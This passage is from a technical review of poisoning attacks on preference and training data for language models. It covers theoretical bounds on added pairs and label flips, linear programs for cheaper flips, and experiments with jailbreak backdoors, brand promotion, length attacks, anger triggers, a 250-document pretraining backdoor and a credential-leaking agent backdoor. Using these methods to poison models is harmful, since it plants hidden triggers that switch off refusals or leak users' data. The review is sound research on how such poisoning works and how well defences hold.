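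In the theorem for RLHF without a KL penalty, the attacker adds identical pairs whose feature difference points along ω. This is correct without clean data, because *g* is then λω. With clean data, *g* usually points elsewhere. Suppose there are two features, and the clean pairs never differ in the second. Clean training gives the weights (1, 0), and the attacker wants (1, 2). With λ = 1, the attacker has to supply *g* = (0, 2). Fifteen pairs that point along (1, 2), with the length given by the theorem, supply (0.8, 1.6). They pull on the first weight, which was already right, and pull too weakly on the second.

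Both vectors give 4 when multiplied by ω, so the count of 15 is still correct. The attacker only has to point the pairs along *g*. The lemma behind the theorem also states the direction as ω, but its proof uses *g*. If many clean pairs hold the first weight in place, the mistake makes little difference.

### What the published bounds establish

The table gives the main bounds from Nika and colleagues for learners that produce one response per prompt. It omits rounding and, for DPO, the permitted error.

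| Learner | Without clean data | With *N* clean pairs |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF without a KL penalty | at most λ*m*²*SA* / (0.2785 *s*²) | at most (2*N* + λ)(*m*²*SA*/*s*² + ‖ω<sub>c</sub>‖*m*√(*SA*)/*s*) / 0.2785 |
| RLHF with a KL penalty | at most λ‖ω‖² / 0.2785 | at most (λ‖ω‖² + 2*N*‖ω‖) / 0.2785 |
| DPO | λ‖θ\* − θ<sub>ref</sub>‖² / 0.2785 | at least the count without clean data, minus *N* |

In the first row, *S* is the number of prompts, *A* the number of responses to each, *m* the margin by which the target policy must beat every other policy, and ω<sub>c</sub> the weights that the clean data produce. As in the work of Rakhsha and colleagues, the attacker only has to compare the target with its neighbours, which differ from it on a single prompt. If some of these neighbours are hard to tell apart from the target by their features, *s* is small and the bound is large. In the last row,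 θ\* and θ<sub>ref</sub> are the parameters of the target and reference policies.

The upper bounds with clean data grow in proportion to *N*, but this does not show that a large clean dataset gives protection. With λ = 1, ‖ω‖ = 2 and 1,000 clean pairs, the bound for RLHF with a KL penalty is 14,379, whichever way the clean pairs point. The true minimum is 15 in the unopposed brand example (if all the other weights are zero) and about 6,340 in the opposed one. Nika and colleagues note that the attacker may need no pairs if the clean data already lead to the target.

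The paper's lower bound for DPO falls as *N* grows. It assumes the best case for the attacker, in which the clean pairs are ones the attacker would have added anyway, so each leaves one fewer to add. This assumption makes the bound valid for every clean dataset, but the bound is useless for large ones because it soon drops below zero. The paper's upper bound for DPO grows with *N* and with the distance between the target and the policy that the clean data produce.

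A separate bound for RLHF with a KL penalty depends on the KL divergence between the target and reference policies. The theorem gives one term as proportional to *N*, the size of the clean dataset, but the last line of the proof has *N*², so it is unclear how the bound grows with *N*.

### How the KL penalty changes the count

Without a KL penalty, the policy chooses the response with the highest reward, however small its lead. The attacker can then use a tiny margin *m*, and if there are no clean data, a single pair is enough. This matches Liu and Zhu's finding that one example can teach a decision boundary. When clean data oppose the target, the attacker can't use such a small margin, because a very small weight in the right direction would require added pairs with enormous feature differences. The theorem avoids this problem with a condition that, for single responses, requires ‖ω‖ to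 be at least 0.64.

With a KL penalty, the size of the reward matters too. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, and the attacker wants one of them to have 99%. The learned policy multiplies each reference probability by e<sup>r/β</sup>, so the rewards must differ by β × log 99, or 4.6β. If the responses differ by one unit in a single feature, that feature's weight must be 4.6β. With λ = 1 and no clean data, the attacker needs 76 pairs when β = 1 but one when β = 0.1. A weak KL penalty helps the attacker because it lets a small reward difference change the policy a lot.

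### Is DPO harder to poison than RLHF?

Nika and colleagues combine two of their bounds to compare the number of pairs needed against each method. For single responses, their result is

$$n_{\mathrm{DPO}}\ \ge\ \kappa\, n_{\mathrm{RLHF}},\qquad \kappa=\frac{\lambda\big(\|\theta^*-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\|-\sqrt{\varepsilon'}\big)^2/0.2785-N}{\big\lceil\big(\lambda\|\omega\|^2+2N\|\omega\|\big)/0.2785\big\rceil}$$

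where ε′ is the permitted squared error in the policy's parameters. The numerator is a lower bound for DPO and the denominator an upper bound for RLHF. From this they conclude that the farther the target is from the reference policy, the more strongly DPO tends to stay near the reference under attack, relative to RLHF.

The theorem implies nothing for large datasets unless the target is very far from the reference, because κ is otherwise negative. HH-RLHF, a widely used public preference dataset, has 160,800 training pairs. With λ = 1, the distance between the parameters would have to exceed 212 for the theorem to imply anything. In the example with two responses, raising the probability of one from 50% to 99% takes a distance of only 4.6. The requirement therefore seems demanding, although Nika and colleagues, who acknowledge it, consider it mild, arguing that attackers' targets often differ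 greatly from the reference policy.

There is also a problem of units. The RLHF learner in this analysis has a penalty on its reward weights ω, while the DPO learner has one on the change in its policy parameters, θ − θ<sub>ref</sub>. In DPO, the implicit reward has the weights β(θ − θ<sub>ref</sub>). Writing ω for these turns the DPO loss into

$$\sum\log\big(1+e^{-\omega\cdot d}\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2\beta^2}\|\omega\|^2$$

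This is the loss of the reward model in RLHF, except that the penalty is 1/β² times as strong. If DPO and RLHF use the same features and the developer multiplies the DPO penalty by β², both methods learn the same policy from any dataset, clean or poisoned.

In the 99% example, with β = 0.1 and no clean data, an attack on RLHF needs one added pair, while an attack on DPO needs 76. If the DPO penalty is 0.01 instead of 1, one pair is enough for DPO as well. The theorem's comparison depends on giving the two penalties the same value of λ even though they apply to quantities of different sizes, so it doesn't show that skipping the reward model makes a learner more robust.

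Outside this simple setting, DPO and RLHF can produce different policies. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that the best policy for RLHF need not minimise the DPO loss. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses in which DPO learns the desired reward or its opposite, depending on how often each pair appears in the data. This can happen even with unlimited, honestly labelled data. An attacker who controls which responses annotators compare might therefore be able to mislead DPO without any false labels. Finding out which method is more vulnerable in practice takes experiments on DPO and PPO.

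### Flipping labels

Nika and colleagues leave label flips to future work. A flip changes the balance of pulls more than an added pair can. A clean pair with feature difference *d* pulls towards *d* with a strength of 1/(1 + e<sup>ω·d</sup>). After a flip, it pulls the opposite way with a strength of 1/(1 + e<sup>−ω·d</sup>). The two strengths add up to 1, so the flip changes the balance by exactly *d*, whatever the weights are. Yang and colleagues proved this property for log-linear DPO.

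In the brand example with 1,000 opposing pairs and a target weight of 2, each flip therefore contributes 2 to the equation, while an added pair contributes at most 0.2785. The attacker needs 883 flips instead of about 6,340 added pairs. But flips cannot produce the unopposed target. If the responses in the clean pairs never differ in the brand feature, relabelling those pairs cannot teach the model anything about it. An annotator who wants to promote the brand has to wait for pairs in which one response mentions it.

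Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, use the fixed effect of a flip to find the cheapest way to reach a given reward model. Let Δ<sub>i</sub> be the feature difference between the first and second responses in pair *i*, and let *p*<sub>i</sub> be the probability that the label favours the first. For a reward model without a penalty, the zero-gradient condition is

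$$\sum_i \Delta_i\,p_i\;=\;\sum_i\Delta_i\,\sigma(\omega\cdot\Delta_i)$$

The labels appear only in a weighted sum on the left. Two sets of labels with the same weighted sum therefore produce the same reward model, and adding a penalty on the weights would not change this. For example, flipping one pair with a feature difference of 4 has the same effect as flipping four pairs with a difference of 1 in the same direction, so an attacker can make one flip instead of four.

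In general, the attacker starts from a set of flips that works and looks for a smaller one. Let *p*<sub>O</sub> be the list of original label probabilities, *p*<sub>A</sub> the list after the planned attack, and ζ the list of changes that will replace it. If Φ is the matrix whose columns are the feature differences Δ<sub>i</sub>, the problem is

$$\min_{\zeta}\ \sum_i|\zeta_i|\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \Phi\zeta=\Phi(p_A-p_O),\qquad 0\le p_O+\zeta\le 1$$

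This is a linear program, which standard software can solve. It allows fractional changes, such as lowering a label's probability from 1 to 0.8. With ten annotators per pair, the attacker could make this change by flipping two of the ten labels, but with one annotator the attacker has to round to a whole flip or none.

### Bounds on the number of flips

Kusaka and colleagues also bound the number of flips needed without solving the program. They use a projection that keeps only the part of the planned changes that affects the reward model through the features. In the example, the pairs have feature differences of 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the planned attack flips the last four. The projection spreads these flips over all five pairs in proportion to their differences, giving changes of 0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2.

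The lower bound on the number of flips is the sum of the squared projected changes divided by the largest projected change. Here the sum of squares and the largest change are both 0.8, so the attacker needs at least one flip, and one is enough. The sum of the projected changes, 1.6, is an upper bound, because all the changes are possible and have the intended effect.

In other cases the projection produces probabilities below 0 or above 1. Kusaka and colleagues then mix the projected changes with the planned ones until every probability is valid. If each pair has only one label, however, the planned attack pushes every label to 0 or 1 and leaves no room for mixing. The upper bound then equals the original number of flips, so it does not guarantee a saving, although the linear program may still find one.

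### Why the number of features matters

The constraint on ζ has one equation per feature, while the attacker can choose one change per pair. With many more pairs than features, many different sets of flips have the same effect, and some may be much smaller than others. If there are at least as many features as pairs and the feature differences are independent, only the original set has that effect.

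Kusaka and colleagues prove that using a richer set of features never reduces the number of label flips needed to reach a given target reward model, and suggest that models with more features are more robust to label flips. The proof assumes that the richer features can reproduce every score the simpler ones can produce on the dataset, so it does not cover every pair of language models of different sizes. It also considers only one target reward model at a time, while an attacker may find many acceptable.

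The same reasoning limits how far a single annotator can reduce the number of flips. The linear program assumes an attacker who sees the whole labelled dataset, knows the features and can flip any label, but an annotator can flip only their own labels. Someone who labels 3,000 pairs for a model with 4,096 features generally cannot replace one set of their own flips with another that has exactly the same effect.

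When developers train the whole network, its features change too, and the number of flips an attack needs is less certain. Several reward models may then fit the altered labels equally well. Kusaka and colleagues therefore derive the minimum number of flips for the worst case, in which the network can learn whatever features best suit the attacker. All the equations then reduce to one, in which each flip counts in proportion to the reward difference that the target model gives the pair. The attack that needs the fewest flips starts with the pairs that have the largest differences. An attacker cannot reach the target with fewer flips, but Kusaka and colleagues warn that this estimate is probably too pessimistic for the defender, because suitable features may not exist and training may not find them.

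### Testing the cheaper flips

Kusaka and colleagues first tested their method on random feature vectors, with two planned attacks that each flipped about 10% of the labels. The method began to reduce the number of flips once there were roughly five times as many pairs as features. The lower bound and the sum of the projected changes differed by a factor of three to four. Given enough data, rounding to whole flips changed the reward model's preferences about a tenth as much as the attack itself did, even when each pair had only one label.

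They then applied it to RLHFPoison, an existing attack that flips labels so that a language model learns to write longer answers. The planned attack flipped 5% of the labels in two public datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which has 73,907 pairs. They trained three models with DPO on the clean labels, the planned flips and the reduced flips. All the parameters changed during training, although the method assumes fixed features. The table shows the average increase in answer length over the model trained on clean labels.

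| Dataset and model | Pairs per feature | Reduction in flips | Longer answers, planned flips | Longer answers, reduced flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 39 | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 31 | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 18 | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
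| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 14 | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |

The savings follow the number of pairs per feature exactly, as the theory predicts. On a third dataset, with only 3,820 pairs, the method saved nothing because every model had more features than training pairs.

The promise that the effect would stay the same held less well. On HH-RLHF, the effect on Phi-3.5-mini fell by half with 30% fewer flips. The effect also fell for the two Llama models, but their results with the planned flips had standard errors of 36 and 55 percentage points, so these drops may be noise. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the effect hardly changed for two models and grew for the third.

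Rounding may account for part of the loss. The linear program has an optimal solution with no more fractional changes than there are features. For Phi-3.5-mini, that allows up to 3,072 fractional changes, while the reduced attack on HH-RLHF uses about 5,600 flips. Another possible cause is that the features change during training.

The experiment also doesn't compare the optimized flips with the simplest way to save flips, which is to run RLHFPoison with a smaller budget. If that attack's effect is roughly proportional to the number of flips, using 30% fewer would still make Phi-3.5-mini's answers about 38% longer, compared with 27% for the optimized flips.

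## Experiments on poisoned preference data

The bounds on flips and added pairs apply to learners with fixed features that train to the exact optimum. Language models meet neither condition, so researchers have also poisoned real training runs and measured how the finished models behave. Most simulate the attacker by editing a public preference dataset, and their models have between 1 and 13 billion parameters.

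### From the reward model to the policy

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) tested whether a malicious annotator could install a backdoor that switches off a model's refusals. The annotator writes a harmful request, adds a trigger at the end and labels the more harmful of two answers as better. Rando and Tramèr simulated this with the harmless-base part of HH-RLHF, about 42,500 pairs in which annotators had marked the less harmful answer. They added the trigger to a random share of the prompts and flipped the labels of those pairs. Then they trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters by SFT and RLHF.

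The reward model was easy to corrupt. The table shows how often it scored the less harmful answer higher, on about 2,200 test pairs.

| Pairs poisoned | 7B, no trigger | 7B, with trigger | 13B, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

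With 212 poisoned pairs (0.5%), the reward model preferred the more harmful answer in most test pairs that contained the trigger. Its accuracy without the trigger did not fall, so an ordinary evaluation would not reveal the attack. At 5% poison, the model reversed almost all its judgements when the trigger was present. A reward model that agrees with the annotators on 74% of pairs would score 26% if it reversed every judgement.

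The final policy was much harder to change than the reward model. Rando and Tramèr generated answers to 224 test prompts with and without the trigger, and used a clean reward model to score their harmfulness. For both model sizes, the backdoor appeared only when they poisoned 5% of the pairs, ten times the share that had corrupted the reward model.

Part of this gap may come from how they measured the reward model. Accuracy measures only which answer scores higher, not by how much, and the reversed differences in reward grew as the poison increased. A small difference in reward changes the policy only slightly because of the KL penalty. More poison also helps the attack in the PPO step, which reuses the same prompts and so includes the trigger more often. But the number of triggered prompts can't be the whole explanation, because two passes of PPO at 3% poison produced a weaker backdoor than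 one pass at 5%, even though the two passes included more triggered prompts in total.

PPO also made the backdoor's harmful behaviour generalise to new prompts, which it did not do in models that had only gone through SFT on the poisoned data. An attacker who wanted harmful answers on a single topic needed to poison only 3% of the data, but the backdoor then worked poorly on other topics.

*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studied an attacker who uses no trigger and adds pairs to a public dataset to make the model mention a certain company, organisation or group, favourably or unfavourably. Another language model wrote the attacker's answers, which closely resembled good answers already in the data. The researchers added 3,500 pairs (1%) to Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset of Reddit answers, and 2,000 pairs (4.6%) to the helpful-base part of HH-RLHF. They also put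 the attacker's answers into the SFT data, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the preference pairs.

The researchers trained a language model with 11 billion parameters and a reward model with 3 billion. Instead of PPO, they used best-of-N training, in which the model writes N answers to each prompt (here 32) and trains on the one with the highest reward. They repeated this three times for each of 24 combinations of name, attitude and dataset. In 18 of them, mentions of the name with the intended attitude became more common from round to round and ended up in at least 10% of the top-ranked answers.

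Favourable mentions were easier to produce than unfavourable ones. In 10 of the 12 favourable cases, at least 95% of the top-ranked answers contained a favourable mention, often in reply to prompts unrelated to the name. Users would soon notice a model that behaved like this. In five of the 12 unfavourable cases, the share of top-ranked answers with an unfavourable mention never rose above 3%.

The poisoned reward models ranked the attacker's answers above the original preferred answers in 80% to 95% of pairs, averaged over the names. Clean reward models did so in 14% to 31% of pairs on HH-RLHF, but in 62% to 67% on the Reddit data. On the Reddit data, the reward model would therefore have learned to prefer the machine-written answers even without the poison, and the poison strengthened that preference.

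### Choosing which labels to flip

If optimal teaching helps a real attacker, well-chosen label flips should have more effect than the same number of random ones. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) compared the two in *RLHFPoison* for an attacker who wants longer answers, which cost more to produce. They flipped 5% of the harmlessness labels in a version of PKU-SafeRLHF with 330,000 pairs, then trained LLaMA-7B with a reward model and PPO.

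The random flips came from all the pairs in which annotators had preferred the shorter answer, so they too favoured longer answers. For the chosen flips, Wang and colleagues took the pairs with the largest difference in length among those whose two answers a clean reward model scored almost equally. They intended this restriction to keep the model harmless. In a further test, they dropped it and chose flips by difference in length alone.

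| Labels flipped | Average length in tokens | Longer than the clean model's answer | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1 | not applicable | 7.4% |
| 5%, random | 73.5 | 57.1% | 13.7% |
| 5%, chosen | 85.6 | 73.1% | 9.9% |
| 5%, chosen for length alone | 116.1 | 82.4% | 16.7% |

The chosen flips added about twice as much length as the random ones and reduced safety less. Without the restriction, they added five times as much but made the model more harmful. Chosen flips also beat random ones on two other models and on HH-RLHF, but not when Wang and colleagues flipped only 1% of the labels.

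They then tried a backdoor meant to lengthen answers only when a question contained a certain common word. The poisoned model's answers were longer than the clean model's for 70.2% of prompts with the word, but also for 54.4% of prompts without it. Flips meant to affect one kind of prompt can thus affect others.

Rando and Tramèr found little benefit from choosing which pairs to poison for their own backdoor. They chose the pairs for which a clean reward model gave the largest difference in harm. At 0.5% poison, this worked less well than choosing pairs at random, as the reward model's accuracy with the trigger was 49.1%, against 42.5% for random pairs. At 3% it worked better, with an accuracy of 29.0% against 38.2%. From 4% upwards the two attacks had almost the same effect, because both came close to completely reversing the reward model's preferences when the trigger was present.

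Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, used a very similar rule against DPO, with a much larger effect. They first trained the victim model on clean labels, then picked the pairs it ranked correctly by the widest margin. They added a trigger to those prompts, flipped the labels and trained the model again. They used the harmless-base data, as Rando and Tramèr did. The table shows how much the trigger lowered the average score a clean reward model gave the victim's answers, after the victim had trained for five passes through the data. Higher numbers mean a stronger backdoor.

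| Pairs poisoned | Llama 2 7B, random | Llama 2 7B, chosen | Mistral 7B, random | Mistral 7B, chosen | Gemma 7B, random | Gemma 7B, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.08 | 2.46 | 0.14 | 1.62 | −0.12 | 2.49 |
| 1% | 0.36 | 2.95 | 0.58 | 4.57 | 1.80 | 5.00 |
| 4% | 3.02 | 5.55 | 3.01 | 6.22 | 5.25 | 5.98 |
| 5% | 4.26 | 5.80 | 3.57 | 6.85 | 6.27 | 7.23 |

Poisoning 1% of the data with selected pairs produced a backdoor about as strong as poisoning 4% with random pairs on Llama 2 and Gemma, and a stronger one on Mistral. Selection therefore reduced the poison the attacker needed by roughly three quarters. Pathmanathan and colleagues claim a larger reduction, with 0.5% selected pairs matching 4% random ones. This fits the harm ratings that GPT-4 gave to Llama 2's answers, which were 3.42 out of 5 for 0.5% selected pairs and 3.43 for 4% random ones, but the other two models needed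 about 1%. At 0.1%, or about 43 pairs, selection made no clear difference.

Without a trigger, the attack needed far more poison. On Mistral, flipping a chosen 25% of the labels had about the same effect as flipping a random 50%. Flipping half the labels at random removes all information about which answers are better, so even the 25% attack mostly cancelled the safety training instead of teaching the opposite. The need for more poison fits the theory, because clean pairs contradict a general preference for harm but not one that depends on a trigger they don't contain.

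More elaborate rules for choosing which pairs to flip did not help. When Pathmanathan and colleagues took the 5% of pairs with the widest margins and narrowed them to 1% by the direction of their gradients, Mistral's score fell from 4.57 to 2.82. Spreading the poisoned pairs over different topics left the score almost unchanged. None of these rules is optimal teaching in the strict sense, because none involves calculating which combination of flips would bring the learner to a given target.

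The linear program from Kusaka and colleagues reduced the number of flips in the attack by Wang and colleagues by 8% to 30%, though some of the effect was lost on HH-RLHF. In 2026, Yang and colleagues added two methods for log-linear DPO that work with whole flips, so the attacker doesn't have to round fractions. Both search for the smallest set of flips whose gradient shifts add up to the one needed. One treats this as a lattice problem, and the other builds the set greedily. Yang and colleagues also derive certificates that no attack with a given number of flips can reach the target. In tests on synthetic data and Stanford Human Preferences, success depended heavily on the geometry of the available shifts.

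Kusaka and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, who devised label-flip attacks both for attackers who know the victim's model and for those who don't. By their account, RLHF was vulnerable in both cases.

Choosing the most effective pairs to poison takes more access than most annotators have. Pathmanathan and colleagues' attacker sees the whole dataset and can train the victim's model on it. If 40 annotators share the work equally, each labels 2.5% of the pairs, which on average would include only about five of the best 212. The best pairs also depend on the model. The top 0.5% for Mistral and Gemma overlapped by only 22%, and Llama 2's had almost none in common with either. A publisher who controls the whole dataset can choose from all the pairs, but still has to guess which model its users will train.

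### Triggers that cover a kind of request

Ordinary users are unlikely to type a fixed string of characters, which limits its use as a trigger. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) designed a backdoor to make a model give harmful help whenever a user expresses anger while making a violent request, whatever the wording. They used GPT-4.1 to write more than 5,000 angry messages, attached some of them to violent requests in harmless-base and flipped the labels. The poison made up 1% or 10% of the preference data. They trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters by SFT and DPO, and used GPT-4.1 to judge whether the answers were harmful. Human checkers agreed with 98.5% of a sample of 200 of its judgments.

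Here the attacker chooses the triggers instead of the pairs. Dutta and colleagues grouped the angry messages by how similarly a language model represents them, then took a typical message from each group. On messages the model had seen in training, these triggers worked only slightly better than random ones in most cases, but the difference was larger on new messages. With 1% of the data poisoned, the attack success rate for Llama-3.1-8B on new messages was 71.7% with chosen triggers and 62.4% with random ones. With 10% poisoned, the rates were 85.6% and 63.4%. The advantage was smaller for OPT-1.3B, at 1 percentage point with 1% poisoned and 7 points with 10%.

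These success rates overstate what the poison added. Dutta and colleagues also poisoned Llama-3.1-8B with a rare word as the trigger, so its poisoned pairs contained none of the angry messages. At 1% poison, this model gave harmful answers to 47.8% of the angry, violent requests. The chosen triggers raised that rate by 24 percentage points. Even on normal requests, each model gave harmful answers about 23% of the time.

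### Is DPO easier to poison than PPO?

Nika et al. conclude from their theorem that DPO tends to resist distant targets better than RLHF. Pathmanathan et al. and Dutta et al. conclude from experiments that DPO is easier to poison than RLHF with PPO.

The theorem concerns how many pairs an attacker must add to bring a learner with fixed features close to one particular policy, if the learner minimises its loss exactly. In the experiments, by contrast, the attacker flips a given share of labels, usually adds a trigger, and succeeds if the model becomes more harmful after a few passes through the data. The theorem doesn't contradict the experiments, because for datasets of this size it implies nothing unless the target is very far from the reference policy.

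The experimental evidence is also weaker than it first appears, because Pathmanathan and colleagues compare their result for selected pairs under DPO with Rando and Tramèr's result for random pairs under PPO. When Pathmanathan and colleagues poisoned a random 10% of pairs, DPO and PPO did about equally badly. They also note that random attacks on either method start to work when around 4% to 5% of pairs are poisoned.

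The amount of training differed too. Pathmanathan and colleagues' most striking results come from DPO models after five passes over the data, while Rando and Tramèr's main results come from one pass of PPO. Pathmanathan and colleagues treat two passes of DPO as equivalent to one pass for a reward model and one for PPO. After two passes, poisoning a chosen 0.5% of pairs gave Llama 2 a score of only 0.78 and Mistral a score of 0.29, slightly below the 0.35 Mistral scored when the pairs were random. Only Gemma, at 2.65, already had a strong backdoor.

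Dutta and colleagues compared the two methods more directly, using the same data and triggers for both. The table shows their attack success rates for Gemma-2B.

| Trigger and poison | DPO, seen messages | PPO, seen messages | DPO, new messages | PPO, new messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word, 1% | 67.5% | 62.5% | 38.8% | 42.0% |
| Chosen messages, 1% | 68.0% | 60.0% | 61.7% | 57.3% |
| Rare word, 10% | 68.0% | 70.1% | 48.0% | 46.3% |
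| Chosen messages, 10% | 75.5% | 68.5% | 76.0% | 69.2% |

For the rare word, "seen" means that the prompt contained the word. PPO had the lower rate in six of the eight comparisons, by at most 8 points. This suggests a modest advantage for PPO, far smaller than the eightfold difference between 0.5% and 4%.

Several differences between the theory and real training might explain why PPO does slightly better in the experiments. For example, real networks change their features as they learn. This makes the theorem less reliable, but the theorem and the experiments could disagree even if features were fixed, because DPO's advantage in the theorem disappears when the developer puts the two penalties on the same scale. None of these researchers compared the two methods with features frozen and unfrozen, so the effect of changing features is unknown.

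There is more evidence for imperfect optimisation. Real training stops long before the optimum, and in these experiments longer training made the poison more effective under both methods. Llama 2's score for 0.5% chosen pairs rose from 0.78 to 2.46 between the second and fifth passes of DPO. Rando and Tramèr's attack with 3% poison failed after one pass of PPO but worked after two. Early stopping therefore gives both methods some protection, and a fair comparison would have to match their progress towards the optimum. A policy trained with PPO may be further from the optimum because it learns from the poison only through a reward model.

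PPO also has to sample a behaviour before it can reinforce it, whereas DPO raises the probability of whatever answer the label prefers, even one the model would almost never write. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 1% of the prompts with a trigger, and PPO samples one answer per prompt. One pass over Rando and Tramèr's prompts would then yield about two harmful answers to reinforce if 0.5% of the prompts were poisoned, and about 21 if 5% were.

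Best-of-N training has the same limitation. If a fraction *p* of the model's answers contain the wanted behaviour, the chance that it appears at least once in 32 independent samples is

$$1-(1-p)^{32}$$

Baumgärtner and colleagues found that their attack succeeded whenever the model mentioned the target name in more than 5.3% of its samples after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In best-of-32 sampling, the reward model can pick a mention only if at least one of the 32 samples contains it. If a share *p* of the model's samples mention the name, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>32</sup>, which is 82% for *p* = 5.3% but only 15% for *p* = 0.5%. The evidence is only a correlation, though, and a name that was easy to teach in SFT may also have been easy to teach the reward model.

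Sampling could also explain why PPO offered so little protection in other experiments. Dutta and colleagues' attack worked with 1% of the data poisoned, but more than a fifth of their PPO models' answers to normal requests were harmful. If the models were similar before PPO, they would have produced plenty of harmful answers for PPO to reinforce. Wang and colleagues wanted longer answers, and any model produces some answers longer than others. Their result also shows that choosing which preference labels to flip can strengthen an attack on PPO, which Pathmanathan and colleagues had doubted.

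Sampling fits the results best of the three explanations, but no one has tested it directly. A direct test would run DPO and PPO on the same poisoned data, starting from several models that differ only in how often they already produce the target behaviour.

### Small models, public data and single annotators

Rando and Tramèr found no difference in robustness between models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but that range is too narrow to predict the behavior of much larger models. The results also may not apply to the leading models, whose developers use preference data that outsiders have not seen. Three of the experiments used the same dataset, harmless-base, so their agreement is limited evidence about other datasets.

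The answers in public datasets usually come from older models than the one being trained. In a live project, annotators compare answers from the current model, and a malicious annotator could tailor prompts to that model. Rando and Tramèr point out that their attack might work differently there. But an annotator who only labels pairs can't insert a trigger, which rules out most of the backdoors above.

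In harmless-base, one person wrote each prompt and chose the label, so 5% of the annotators can corrupt 5% of the pairs. If three random annotators labelled each pair and the majority decided, the same 5% would hold a majority on only 0.7% of pairs. To hold a majority on 5% of pairs, an attacker would need about 13.5% of the annotators. The attacker may need fewer, because a single malicious vote can decide a pair on which the two honest annotators disagree.

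These experiments also do not show whether an attacker must poison a certain share of the data or a certain number of pairs. Rando and Tramèr, Pathmanathan and colleagues, and Dutta and colleagues all varied the share of poison in a dataset of fixed size, so the two changed together. The theory predicts that the number of poisoned pairs matters when the clean data do not oppose the attacker's target. If so, the 212 pairs that corrupted Rando and Tramèr's reward model could also corrupt one trained on a million pairs, where they would be 0.02% of the data.

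## Experiments on poisoned demonstrations and training text

In 2023, researchers began to poison instruction tuning, the supervised fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions. That year, Wan and colleagues used as few as 100 poisoned demonstrations to make the language model T5 treat a chosen phrase as negative, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). *Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports that Shu and colleagues used poisoned data to make a model include particular terms in its answers.

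Poisoning studies often reported the amount of poison as a share of the data. Souly and colleagues tested whether an attacker instead needs a fixed number of poisoned documents.

### The same 250 documents at every scale

The researchers pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained models of each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a computing budget. They also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and twice as much data, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset and trained three models for every combination. The poison was intended to make the model write gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable, and counted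 an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250 or 500, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest. The number of poisoned documents a model saw before the backdoor appeared was also similar across runs, especially those with 500.

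These three amounts are so far apart that the number needed could rise from just over 100 for the smallest model to almost 250 for the largest without changing the final results, though that would still be little growth for 20 times as much data. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which could hide a dilution of the poison by the extra clean data. The runs with half and twice the data are evidence against this, but they cover only a fourfold range of data.

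To place 250 documents in a corpus, an attacker would also have to alter far more than 250 web pages, because developers discard most of what they collect. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates the number at 100,000 to 1 million.

Souly and colleagues then resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack required more of them when each poisoned batch contained a higher proportion of poison. The researchers suspect that the model must be updated on poisoned data a certain number of times, however many poisoned examples each update includes.

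The fine-tuning experiments varied the amount of clean data much more widely, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. According to the equation the researchers fitted to the results, 80% success takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. GPT-3.5-turbo, which learned the switch to German, passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes. The equation for that model gives 32 to 37, so these formulas are only a rough guide. The learning rate mattered more than the amount of clean data. On 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate 16-fold cut the number of poisoned examples GPT-3.5-turbo needed from 90 to 20.

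Producing gibberish, switching language and complying with a request are all simple behaviours, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether complex ones require more poison. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found that one complex behaviour does. They trained an agent, a model that acts by calling software tools, to add a call that leaks the user's credentials once the date in its instructions reached a certain year. Across 161 fine-tuning runs of a model with 4 billion parameters, the model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. The backdoor became common from about 1,000 examples. Varying the amount of clean data fourfold did not change this.

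Near that threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost the same training loss, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

### Why more clean data made so little difference

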